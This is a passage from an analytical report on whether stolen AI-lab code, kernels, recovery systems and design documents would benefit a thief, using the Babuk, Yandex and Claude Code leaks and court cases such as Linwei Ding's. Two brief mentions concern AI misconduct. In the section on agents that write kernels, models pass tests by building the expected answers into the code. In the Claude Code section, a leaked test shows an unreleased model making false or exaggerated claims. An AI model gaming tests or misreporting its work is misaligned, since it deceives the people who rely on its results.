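A schedule such as DualPipe contains no chip instructions, but its usefulness can still depend on the cluster. The T-Rex team considered a close relative, DualPipeV, and rejected it. DualPipeV keeps two pieces of the model on each chip, which roughly doubles the memory needed for weights and gradients. The team's simpler schedule already used up to 54.6 of the 64 gigabytes on an Ascend 910C. DualPipeV's main benefit is to hide the time spent sending tokens to sub-networks, which was only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's fast links. A thief with the same cluster could have spent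 weeks getting DualPipeV to work for little gain.

DeepSeek added support for Huawei's Ascend chips to FlashMLA, DeepGEMM and DeepEP on 30 September 2026, 19 months after the first release. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) links to separate Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and DeepEP, which suggests that the original code couldn't simply be switched over. It says Huawei and DeepSeek collaborate through TileLang, a kernel-writing language that now supports Ascend. DeepSeek had already used TileLang for most of V4's small kernels. If a victim writes kernels in a language that supports several kinds of chip, a thief has less to rewrite but still needs to tune tile sizes and schedules.

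*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows that DeepSeek's newest inference system still uses the released FlashMLA and DeepGEMM libraries, with new kernels added. A stolen kernel library could therefore stay useful for more than one generation of models if the thief can keep extending it.

DeepSeek's 2025 release left out the system that joined the released parts together. That April, the company said it wouldn't publish its full inference engine, partly because the engine depended heavily on internal infrastructure. On 1 December 2026, it did release DeepInfer, a production inference framework for Ascend chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a Global Times article, describes DeepInfer as a way to spare other teams the slow work of adapting CUDA-centred software.

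### Keeping thousands of chips working

Even a framework that runs fast on every chip depends on the chips continuing to work. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, hardware failed roughly 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.78 hours. If each failure had stopped training for an hour, Meta would have lost 36% of its training time, compared with 3% if each had stopped it for five minutes.

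*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a recovery system that kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive up to 97% of the time. It checks the network, chips and operating systems every few seconds. If an alert clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust removes that machine and restarts the job. Otherwise it runs tests, and if these find nothing, it tries a plain restart. If the restart fails, it undoes the latest change to the training code.

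Some faulty chips give wrong answers without reporting an error, and only during real training. To find a machine with such a chip among 24, numbered 0 to 23, ByteRobust runs a small version of the job on six groups of four, then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six and runs it again. If the group 12–15 goes wrong in the first run and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong in the second, machine 13 must be at fault, because it is the only one in both groups.

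When a job merely hangs, ByteRobust compares what every process is doing, finds the group of machines that contains all the processes behaving differently, and replaces the whole group with prepared spares. This temporarily idles some healthy machines but lets thousands of others resume training. For a job on 1,024 machines, Wan and colleagues calculated that four spares would be enough 99% of the time. The system also saves the state of training after every step and spreads the backups across machines it is unlikely to remove together.

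The case over Google's cluster designs shows that thieves want this kind of material, but much of it would be hard to use elsewhere. ByteRobust is about 40,000 lines long and relies on ByteDance's internal job scheduler and metadata system. Its alarm thresholds suit ByteDance's network, and its number of spare machines is based on how often ByteDance's machines have failed. A thief would have to replace the internal services and collect new failure records. A rival could probably get most of the benefit by writing its own version from the published paper, which explains the methods well. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine after a simple check resolved 33% of failures and restarting resolved another 23%, while the more complex regrouping test was needed for only 1%.

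The timing of a theft matters too. ByteDance's engineers kept improving the training code while their models trained, and ByteRobust installed the new versions during restarts. Utilisation on the mixture-of-experts run ended at 1.58 times its starting level. Someone who copied the code in the first week would have missed that gain. The final version also contains changes that the engineers could only have tested at full scale.

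Recovery software also has to change with the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others update the weights, so restarting everything after one failure throws away unfinished answers. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes RobustRL, which restarts only the part that failed and reconnects it to the rest. In a test with very frequent failures, RobustRL kept training productive 80% of the time, 20% better than ByteRobust.

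### Agents that write kernels

If AI agents can write fast kernels for any chip, thieves have one less major reason to need the victim's hardware. Agents already do this well on easy tests. KernelBench, a public benchmark, tests whether they can write faster replacements for pieces of PyTorch code. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists three systems whose kernels, running on Nvidia's A100 chip, were correct on all of KernelBench's second-level tasks and averaged 2.7 to 3.6 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch.

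These averages overstate the agents' skill, because ordinary PyTorch runs operations one by one and is easy to beat. A few very large gains can also skew them. One system's kernels were on average 10.2 times as fast on the H100, but only 2.6 times as fast by the geometric mean, which gives extreme results less weight. Models also sometimes pass the tests by building the expected answers into the kernel instead of computing them.

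Beating the best human-written kernels is harder. *AVO* (2026), which uses agents to search for better attention kernels on Nvidia's newest chips, reports that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep knowledge of the hardware and many rounds of testing. Agents can easily run repeated tests, so they should help thieves most once they have a kernel that works but is slow.

The T-Rex team built such an agent, AuraKernel, for Ascend chips. It starts from a correct kernel and uses a mathematical model of the chip to choose promising tile sizes. It then changes the code, checks the answers, measures the speed and keeps any improvement. It also saves what worked for use in later kernels. AuraKernel, the new division of the model and the merged kernels were among the reasons for the rise to 34.22%.

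The team also explains that Ascend is difficult for agents because language models have learned from much more public CUDA code than code for other chips, and because an Ascend kernel has two halves that must agree with each other. Agents are therefore weakest on the chips that a thief without access to Nvidia hardware would have to use. DeepSeek's Ascend releases give future models more examples to learn from, so this gap will probably narrow.

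For single kernels, then, different chips are already a weak barrier that would mostly delay a thief with good engineers and agents, but they remain a stronger barrier for whole training systems. An agent can test a kernel on one chip within minutes and retry hundreds of times. However, the clipping fault appeared only on four chips, and some of ByteDance's faults appeared only on thousands. A thief would have to find such faults on a large cluster, where each failed attempt leaves thousands of expensive chips idle.

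## What leaked source code enabled others to build

Private source code sometimes becomes public because an insider releases it or someone publishes it by mistake. Anyone can then try to use it, and researchers can look for what was built from it. Criminals have built a great deal from leaked ransomware code. Developers have studied leaked commercial code closely and imitated parts of it, but nobody has publicly identified a successful competing product that came from it.

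### Ransomware built on Babuk

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. In 2021, a developer in the Babuk gang leaked the source code of its lockers, the programs that do the encrypting. One of them targeted ESXi, VMware software that runs many virtual computers on one server. *Hypervisor Ransomware*, by a security company's research arm, SentinelLABS, identified ten ransomware families whose ESXi lockers were based on the leaked code. They appeared between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, roughly a year or more after the leak.

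To trace programs built from Babuk's leaked code, the researchers compiled the code themselves and used the result as a reference. They searched for programs containing an ungrammatical log message from Babuk's source, "Doesn't encrypted files", and compared each one with the reference. Some still had Babuk's function for searching folders, its encryption and its default name for the ransom note. Reports had also attributed a wave of attacks in February 2023 to Babuk's code, but the ransomware in those attacks shared only an open-source encryption routine with Babuk and had an entirely different main function.

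The gangs used the code in different ways. Ransom House ran it almost unchanged, and the ransom note's wording was the most original part of its locker. Another group added to the list of file types it encrypts. Conti, a large gang with middle managers and a human resources department, may have extended the code. Leaked chats from early 2021 show that Conti was struggling to get its own ESXi locker to work. A Conti locker appeared in April 2022, seven months after Babuk's source leaked, and an apparent prototype resembled Babuk's but was more advanced. SentinelLABS can't be sure that the leak explains the resemblance, because the gangs may have shared code or hired the same developer.

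Leaked code helped the weaker groups most. According to SentinelLABS, it let criminals attack Linux systems even if they might not have had the expertise to write a working program themselves, and groups with fewer resources were less likely to change the code much. The lockers of four better-known gangs showed no obvious similarity to Babuk's.

The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators* quotes an analyst at its parent company, Recorded Future, who counted 88 supposedly new ransomware variants in the first four months of 2023. Most were recycled code from Babuk, Conti, LockBit and others.

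Strangers can easily take over a locker because it is a complete program that does one job and needs no private data or services run by its authors. ESXi is a standard product, so the new owner can use the locker in much the same setting as the authors and see immediately whether it has encrypted the files. Babuk's leaked material also included a builder, a tool for producing customised lockers, so newcomers didn't have to do the kind of preparation that ReproBridge's packages provided for research code. A copied locker is worth nearly as much to a criminal as the original, since victims don't choose between lockers.

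Getting the stolen copy to work took almost no effort, so using it saved nearly all the effort of writing a locker. The saving was largest for groups that couldn't have written one themselves. Some parts of an AI lab's codebase are similarly self-contained, such as a deduplication tool or an RL task in its container, but a training framework tied to a private job scheduler is not.

### Yandex's search code

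The Russian technology company Yandex lost far more code than Babuk did, but much less visibly came of it. In January 2023, 44.7 gigabytes of source files from Yandex's apps and services appeared online. Techzine's *Massive leak of Yandex code reveals 1922 search ranking factors* reports that the company blamed a former employee.

The ranking factors are the signals Yandex's search engine uses to order its results. Specialists in getting websites ranked higher studied them for clues, and *Yandex Data Leak* (Taylor, 2023) examines them for readers in that trade. These specialists wanted to learn from the code how to influence Yandex's search engine, not build another one.

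Yandex (2023) said publicly that the leaked fragments were outdated and differed from the code then in use, and that some had never been part of a working service. Yandex had an obvious reason to play down the leak, but in the same statement it admitted to embarrassing discoveries, including racial slurs in the code and a way for staff to recommend any product in the company's grocery service without labelling it as an advertisement.

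Yandex admitted that its policy of zero tolerance for bugs sometimes led engineers to put temporary manual fixes on top of automatic systems. In search, for example, they adjusted filters by hand to keep out illegal and offensive material. These fixes could make the code less useful to a stranger, who might not know which ones to keep. The same problem arises with unexplained configuration settings.

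No search engine built on the leaked code is publicly known. A rival would also have needed an up-to-date index of the web, records of what users click on, and enough computers to answer their searches. Anyone with all of that probably already had a search engine. Taylor reports that in 2015 another former employee tried to sell Yandex's search code for around $30,000. That is very little for the core of a national search engine, but as with Mercor's data, a black-market price is a poor measure of usefulness.

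### The Claude Code leak

In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A coding agent consists of a language model and an agent harness (distinct from an evaluation harness), which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls what it may do. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the leak included the harness but not the weights of the Claude models.

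Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers install software. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the processed program to its original source code. On 31 March the developer Chaofan Shou announced that he had found it. *Inside Claude Code* puts the exposed code at over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes the company calling the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

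Engineers found several ideas in the code that they could use without copying any of it, including the design of the agent's memory. A short index is always in the model's context, but it contains only pointers to other files, which the agent opens when it needs them. The agent can search transcripts of old sessions but never loads them whole. According to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a blog post by a regular user, the agent updates the detailed file before the index and treats anything it remembers as a hint to check. The post also describes a background process that tidies the memory once at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since it last ran.

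The code also contained some of Anthropic's operating experience. According to a comment, the feature that compresses long conversations had failed at least 50 times in a row in each of 1,279 sessions, wasting about 250,000 calls a day. Only a company with a great many users could have collected those figures. The fix was three lines of code that switch the feature off after three consecutive failures. Unusually, anyone reading the code could see the reason for the limit as well as the limit itself.

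Other material concerned unreleased Anthropic products. The blog post reports 44 switches for hidden features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the files also held test results for an unreleased model, which nobody could have learned by using the product. In those results, one version of the model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

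Extending the leaked program itself would have been unpleasant, especially for people new to the code. AkitaOnRails found one function that was 3,167 lines long, with conditions nested twelve levels deep.

### What became of the rewrites

Anthropic asked GitHub to remove copies of the leaked code. GitHub applied the request to a whole network of 8,100 repositories (project folders). The next day, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but one repository and 96 listed copies.

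By then, a programmer had used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other languages. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* reports that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The best-known rewrite, Claw Code, began in Python and later moved to Rust. According to an early copy of its introduction on GitHub, the programmer had studied the exposed code, and the Python version was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement" for the original.

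Claw Code attracted a lot of attention. ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026), a page about popular GitHub projects, compares how many stars (user bookmarks) several projects had in June 2026.

| Project | Stars, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claw Code | 193,624 |
| Claude Code's official page | 131,730 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 90,388 |
| LazyCodex | 889 |
| Gajae-Code | 511 |

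The last two are the tools that Claw Code's maintainers recommend for real work. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* page describes the project as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and explains that AI agents maintain it automatically. By mid-2026 the project had published no finished release, so users had to build it from source. Developers were still active, but some of their work was basic. A faulty merge had broken the build, and they were also fixing a flaw that could let a session reach files it shouldn't.

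The stars therefore measure curiosity far better than use. Some people may have starred the repository for the leaked code itself, which it seems to have contained before the rewrite replaced it.

AI tools had made it possible to start a rewrite, Claw Code, within about a day, but ten weeks later it was still not a serious competitor. One reason is that developers had plenty of professional harnesses they could build on legally and for free, because OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had all developed their coding agents in the open. Claw Code also came without a model. Its set-up instructions include entering a key for Anthropic's paid service, though it can also use other companies' models or one running on the user's own computer. Someone who used it with Claude would still have been paying Anthropic for the model, which is the most valuable part.

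### Whether rival coding tools gained

Axios called the leak "a free engineering education" for Anthropic's competitors, who copied features of Claude Code in the following months. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) covers the source code of eleven coding agents, including the leaked snapshot of Claude Code, with versions from both April and July 2026 for eight of them. The table lists some of the features that competitors had copied from Claude Code by July. The last column is inferred from what each feature does.

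| Feature of Claude Code | Who uses it | Visible without the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the events to which users can attach their own commands | Codex | Yes, users need the names |
| File format for plugins | OpenHands | Yes, plugin authors need it |
| Folder where users keep skills, or reusable instructions | OpenCode | Yes, it is on the user's disk |
| Division of the prompt into a fixed part and a changing part, which saves computing | OpenHands | Probably, from the program's requests to the model |

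Most of these look like attempts to be compatible with a popular product, and Codex has a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions. A rival could have built them all without the leak. Axios notes that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code before March. Copying was also routine among agents whose code was public. Code comments in one of them, Hermes, credit four other agents for particular ideas.

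Some features that spread in these months are less visible from outside. One is loading a tool's description only when the agent needs it, which shortens Claude Code's opening prompt by about 40%. Only one of the agents did this in April, and three did by July, but Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had arrived at it independently. The April and July versions also both date from after the leak, so the study can't show whether the leak made rivals copy faster.

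The study also did not measure whether any rival's tool got better at programming. There is some reason to expect only a small effect. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real problems from public software projects. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program with a harness of about 100 lines, reportedly solved at least 74% of them, while Claude Code reportedly solved 72.7%. These figures suggest that most of Claude Code's half a million lines serve purposes other than solving programming problems. They don't show that the small harness is better, because the developers ran the tests themselves and used different models. Barbaste and colleagues found that much of the code in large harnesses is for safety, convenience and extensions.

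Good harness design still seems to raise scores by a few points. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited in the study, software automatically improved a simple harness. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and better tools by 3.3, and the improved harness also worked with other families of models. So the memory design in the leaked code could have helped a rival. But if software can find such improvements by trial and error, a rival with enough computing power could find its own.

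Whatever rivals learned from the snapshot also became outdated quickly. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million in the three months to July, and Claude Code itself changed considerably after March.

The Claude Code leak is weaker evidence about the rest of an AI lab's software. A harness is part of the finished product, so customers can observe much of what it does. They can't observe a data pipeline or a training framework, so the source code of either would contain more that a rival couldn't learn in other ways. That code would probably also be harder to use, for the same reasons Yandex's code was.

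### Why a secret theft could turn out differently

SentinelLABS could trace Babuk's code because an attack leaves a copy of the program for investigators to find. A company that trained a model with a stolen framework would not release the framework, and an engineer who only read stolen code for ideas would leave even less evidence. Researchers would probably miss the uses that matter most to an AI lab, so the absence of known products built on commercial leaks is only weak evidence that nobody benefited.

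The law also explains some of the contrast between ransomware and commercial software. A firm that openly sold a product containing Yandex's or Anthropic's code would risk a lawsuit, but a ransomware gang has no reason to care about that. Copyright protects the code as written but not the ideas behind it, so firms sometimes use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and writes a description, and a separate team that has never seen the original builds a program from it. AkitaOnRails argues that Claw Code doesn't meet this standard, since its own documents acknowledge direct study of the leaked code. A thief beyond the reach of the victim's courts could use the code directly, as the gangs did.

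A public leak and a private theft also affect competition differently. Suppose five rivals each save two months of work by reading a leaked codebase. They all gain on the victim but not on each other. If one rival had secretly stolen the same code, it would have gained two months on the other four as well as the victim.

Thousands of developers analyzed Claude Code's leaked source within hours and published their findings, so a rival's engineers could quickly read a summary of the memory design. But a thief who wanted to keep the theft secret would have to do that analysis alone or with AI agents, and might take longer to achieve the same two-month saving.

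Keeping a theft secret would matter most for Anthropic's unreleased features. After the public leak, Anthropic knew that its competitors had seen its plans, so it could change them. If it hadn't noticed a theft, it would have had no reason to change them.

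## Court cases over stolen self-driving code and Google's AI infrastructure designs

A lawsuit can bring a secret theft of code to light. These cases often show that an engineer took files and kept them, but they show very little about what the files were worth to a competitor. They ought to be the best evidence on that question, because a judge can order a rival to hand over its own software for comparison, which no outside researcher could do.

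Under American law, prosecutors in a trade secret theft case must prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. They don't have to prove that anyone benefited. A company that sues a rival, however, must connect the rival itself to the theft. Some states let the company argue that an engineer who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California rejects that argument, and federal courts in California heard all the cases below.

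### Waymo, Tesla and Valeo

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sued Uber in 2017. It alleged that Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber soon bought. Much of the material concerned the design of lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to measure distances. The companies settled in February 2018, during the first week of the trial. Uber gave Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information.

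An outside expert then reviewed Uber's software. In November 2019, Uber told investors that the expert had made adverse findings about some of the software's functions, and that it might have to redesign them or pay Waymo for a licence. This is the closest any of the cases came to public proof that a rival used stolen material. But the expert's report is confidential, so outsiders don't know how much of those functions came from Waymo or whether they made Uber's cars drive better. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division about a year later, but the sale doesn't show that Waymo's secrets were useless, because the division had been losing a lot of money and one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in 2018.

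Levandowski also faced 33 criminal counts. He pleaded guilty to one and had to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The guilty plea concerned a weekly progress report that included notes on technical problems the team had already overcome, a kind of history that source code usually leaves out.

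In 2019, Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, an engineer who had left its Autopilot driver-assistance team for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted putting copies of Autopilot's source code in his personal cloud account but denied passing them on. Tesla demanded to see some of Xpeng's code, though it never sued the company. Cao settled in 2021, and no court found that Tesla's code had reached Xpeng's cars. Xpeng later built a capable driver-assistance system, but so did Chinese carmakers that hadn't hired Cao.

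A case against Nvidia came closer to testing whether a company had used stolen code. The French supplier Valeo and Nvidia were both working on parking assistance for Mercedes-Benz when Valeo engineer Mohammad Moniruzzaman moved to Nvidia and worked on the same project. Valeo said he later shared his screen on a video call and its staff recognized their own source code. Midpage's *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), a summary of the main ruling, notes that Moniruzzaman was convicted of trade secret theft in Germany. Nvidia dismissed him and tried to undo his contributions to its code, but Valeo argued that it had missed some.

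In August 2025 the judge let Valeo's claims over four of its alleged secrets go forward, because a jury might infer from circumstantial evidence that Nvidia had used them. The judge rejected the claims over three others. The companies settled in December 2025, before a jury decided the case.

The engineer was well placed to make use of the stolen code, because he knew it and was building the same kind of product for the same customer. If he did use it, though, the clean-up would have removed only part of the benefit. For example, if Nvidia's programmers had learned from a stolen file that a certain sensor gives false readings in heavy rain, they would still know to check for that fault after deleting every line he wrote.

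### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Unlike the self-driving cases, which concern sensors and driving software, the case of Linwei Ding concerns the infrastructure for training large AI models. It is the most fully documented theft of that kind. Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, particularly software for GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

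Many of the documents were notes that Ding had compiled from text and screenshots on Google's internal website. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets. The Wire China reported that 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the total, contained alleged secrets.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories. The last column of the table is an inference about what a start-up would have needed to use the secrets in each category. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and a SmartNIC is a network card that takes over some of a server's communication work.

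| Category | What the documents describe | What a start-up would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inner workings of the TPU's four main components | Chip designers and an advanced chip factory |
| 2 | The design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | The same, plus engineers to build the machines |
| 3 | The design of software that connects TPUs and gives them work | TPUs or very similar chips |
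| 4 | The design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines | GPUs and a company to build the servers |
| 5 | The design of software that connects GPUs and gives them work | GPUs and good programmers |
| 6 | The design of a custom chip component in the SmartNIC | Chip designers and a factory |
| 7 | The design of the SmartNIC's networking software | The card itself or a close substitute |

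The indictment also describes Google's Cluster Management System, the "brain" that ranks jobs and assigns them to the hardware. The system has no category of its own, but categories 3 and 5 come closest because they cover the software that distributes work among groups of chips.

In 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and he joined its meetings with potential investors while still working at Google. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop a cluster management system for training large models. In a company document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

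### What Zhisuan could have built

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, had read the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system, or even parts of it. They could both be right, because a team that knows how Google arranged its software can avoid many arguments about design but still has to write the software and get it working.

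The hardware designs would have been the hardest part to use. In early 2023 Ding and Rongshu's chairman were planning to buy Nvidia chips, and Google's TPU designs would have been little help in running them. When Zhisuan began looking for partners, it had two full-time employees and one part-timer, too few to design a chip, though a bigger organisation might have managed it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that Ding intended to help entities controlled by the Chinese government, including by working on custom AI chips.

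Zhisuan also could not have afforded a large cluster. In 2023, Ding and Rongshu's chairman asked investors for between $5 million and $8 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, $8 million would buy about 270 chips, with nothing left for buildings or salaries, while 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. Zhisuan would therefore have had to run its software on other organisations' clusters. Ding told his main backer that a state-owned company in Shanghai would provide computing power on certain conditions.

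That leaves the software for GPU clusters, which fitted both Zhisuan's plans and Ding's own job. Design documents are more likely than code to explain why engineers arranged a system as they did, which would help a team working with different chips and networks. But the indictment describes the seven categories as containing designs and specifications, with no mention of source code. Zhisuan's programmers would have had to work out all the details the documents left open. Unlike the agents in the MirrorCode tests, they would have had no original program to run and no tests to check their work against.

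Some of this was also available for free. Google had published a paper in 2015 about Borg, an older cluster manager, and had released a related open-source program called Kubernetes. Neither system is designed specifically for training large models, so the stolen documents probably covered much more. Even without the theft, though, Zhisuan would have had this public material to build on.

If Zhisuan had succeeded, nobody could have said how much of its success came from the documents and how much from Ding's memory. Ding already knew a good deal about GPU software, and his lawyers argued that the notes were meant to help him remember his work. When Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal website, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge wasn't, once a person had left the job.

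Two companies that considered hiring Ding before he founded Zhisuan had doubts about his experience, according to recruiter feedback quoted in The Wire China. Meituan thought he had done too little GPU research and development. The other worried that people who leave Google may not adapt well elsewhere, because its systems are mostly built in-house and tightly integrated. For the same reason, Google's design documents would presumably need a lot of adapting before another company could use them.

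The investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down the 2023 pitch because it wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would be built. Ding had been copying documents for nearly a year by then. He may have been holding details back, but the rejection at least shows that having the files didn't guarantee a convincing plan. MiraclePlus, a start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan and took a 7% stake. Its standard terms gave every company $300,000 for that share, so the price isn't evidence of what Google's designs were worth.

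The documents would probably have saved a competent team some months of design work on GPU cluster software, and much less on everything else. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, about three months after he incorporated Zhisuan and a day before he was due to fly to Beijing. No working product is publicly known, so the savings were never tested. Prosecutors alleged that the demonstration video he sent to MiraclePlus showed technology that Google had built.

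### The verdict and the appeals

In January 2026, a jury deliberated for less than three hours before convicting Ding on all 14 counts, one of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each category. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). At an earlier hearing, the judge had pointed out that the copying ended in spring 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn.

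Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them, according to The Wire China. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning. The trial therefore established that he took the files and still had them a year and a half after he began taking them, but not that Zhisuan had used them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

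On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The judge also ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Restitution compensates a victim for its losses, so the figure does not measure how much the designs could have saved a competitor.

Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant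 theft, which could be true even if Zhisuan had gained nothing.

The prosecution and defence disagreed about how carefully Google had guarded the documents. According to the indictment, only employees who needed the secrets for their work could see them, but the defence argued at trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding had copied. The jury evidently considered Google's precautions legally sufficient. Still, a document that tens of thousands of people can read is easy to steal, even if a thief can build little with it.

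### xAI's suits against OpenAI and a former engineer

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that departing employees had taken source code and other secrets to their new employer. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes Judge Rita Lin's first ruling on the case, in February 2026. Two engineers had transferred xAI's code to their own devices, the judge wrote, but nothing indicated that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do it. (A judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so this wasn't a finding that the engineers had done it.)

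One of the engineers allegedly copied the code a day after accepting OpenAI's offer and about a month before starting a similar job there, according to a court document published by Mealey's (2026). But xAI gave no facts to show that its former employees had used anything stolen once they were at OpenAI (Miller, 2026, *Musk's xAI failed to allege OpenAI stole trade secrets, US judge says*).

xAI's lawyers argued that they couldn't get evidence of OpenAI's role until discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents, but a court allows discovery only if the complaint is already plausible. They also asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Judge Lin refused, saying that xAI should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

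xAI's revised complaint concentrated on a presentation that one of the two engineers, Xuechen Li, had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and later training stages, which Li understood, and had wanted secrets about its Grok 4 model. In June 2026 Lin dismissed this version too, and ruled that xAI could not file it again. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, the judge wrote, and xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that xAI was still suing Li separately, and that he denied wrongdoing.

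xAI may have emphasised Li's presentation to OpenAI in its revised complaint because it thought a talk by a knowledgeable engineer would help a rival more than its code would. It also had a legal reason to emphasise the presentation, which was a direct contact between Li and OpenAI. The court dismissed the case before any expert compared the two companies' software.

### Why a benefit seldom shows up in court

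Even a code comparison might not have settled much. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, asks how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used stolen secrets. Code comparison works best when a thief copies a program closely, because experts can look for identical functions, comments or mistakes. One such mistake, an ungrammatical message, exposed the users of Babuk's ransomware code. Much of the valuable know-how in an AI lab's codebase would leave no such marks in a thief's code.

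Suppose a rival steals a lab's settings for mixing its training data. The rival sees that the lab uses 18% program code, tries 17% and 19% in a few small experiments, and settles on 19%. The number in its files differs from the victim's, and its experiment logs look like honest work. The rival has avoided most of the experiments needed to search the whole range, but an expert who compared the two codebases line by line would find no sign of copying. An AI agent could also rewrite a stolen program in another language, as happened with Claude Code, which would remove much of the evidence of copying.

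Settlements are another obstacle. A trial over damages would come closest to measuring the net saving from a theft, because American law lets a victim claim what the thief unjustly gained, and both sides would have to put a figure on it. None of these cases reached a verdict on damages. Companies have good reasons to settle first, since a trial is expensive and might expose the secrets in dispute. Courts try to prevent that by keeping technical evidence confidential, but this also means outsiders can't use it to judge how useful the secrets were. For example, the public description of Ding's category 5 is a single sentence.

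The remedies also limit what these cases can show. A company accused of using stolen code usually promises to remove it, as Uber did, or tries to remove it, as Nvidia did, so nobody can observe what the company would have achieved by keeping the code.

The thieves who end up in court are also unusual. Google began searching Ding's records after someone reported his public presentation in Beijing, and Valeo spotted its code because an engineer shared the wrong window. A careful thief working for an established company abroad might never appear in court, and would probably be better at using what he took. But victims and prosecutors are more likely to pursue a case if they believe the secrets were valuable. The first bias seems stronger, so these cases probably understate what a capable thief could gain.

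## Soviet propeller milling and the Los Alamos weapons codes

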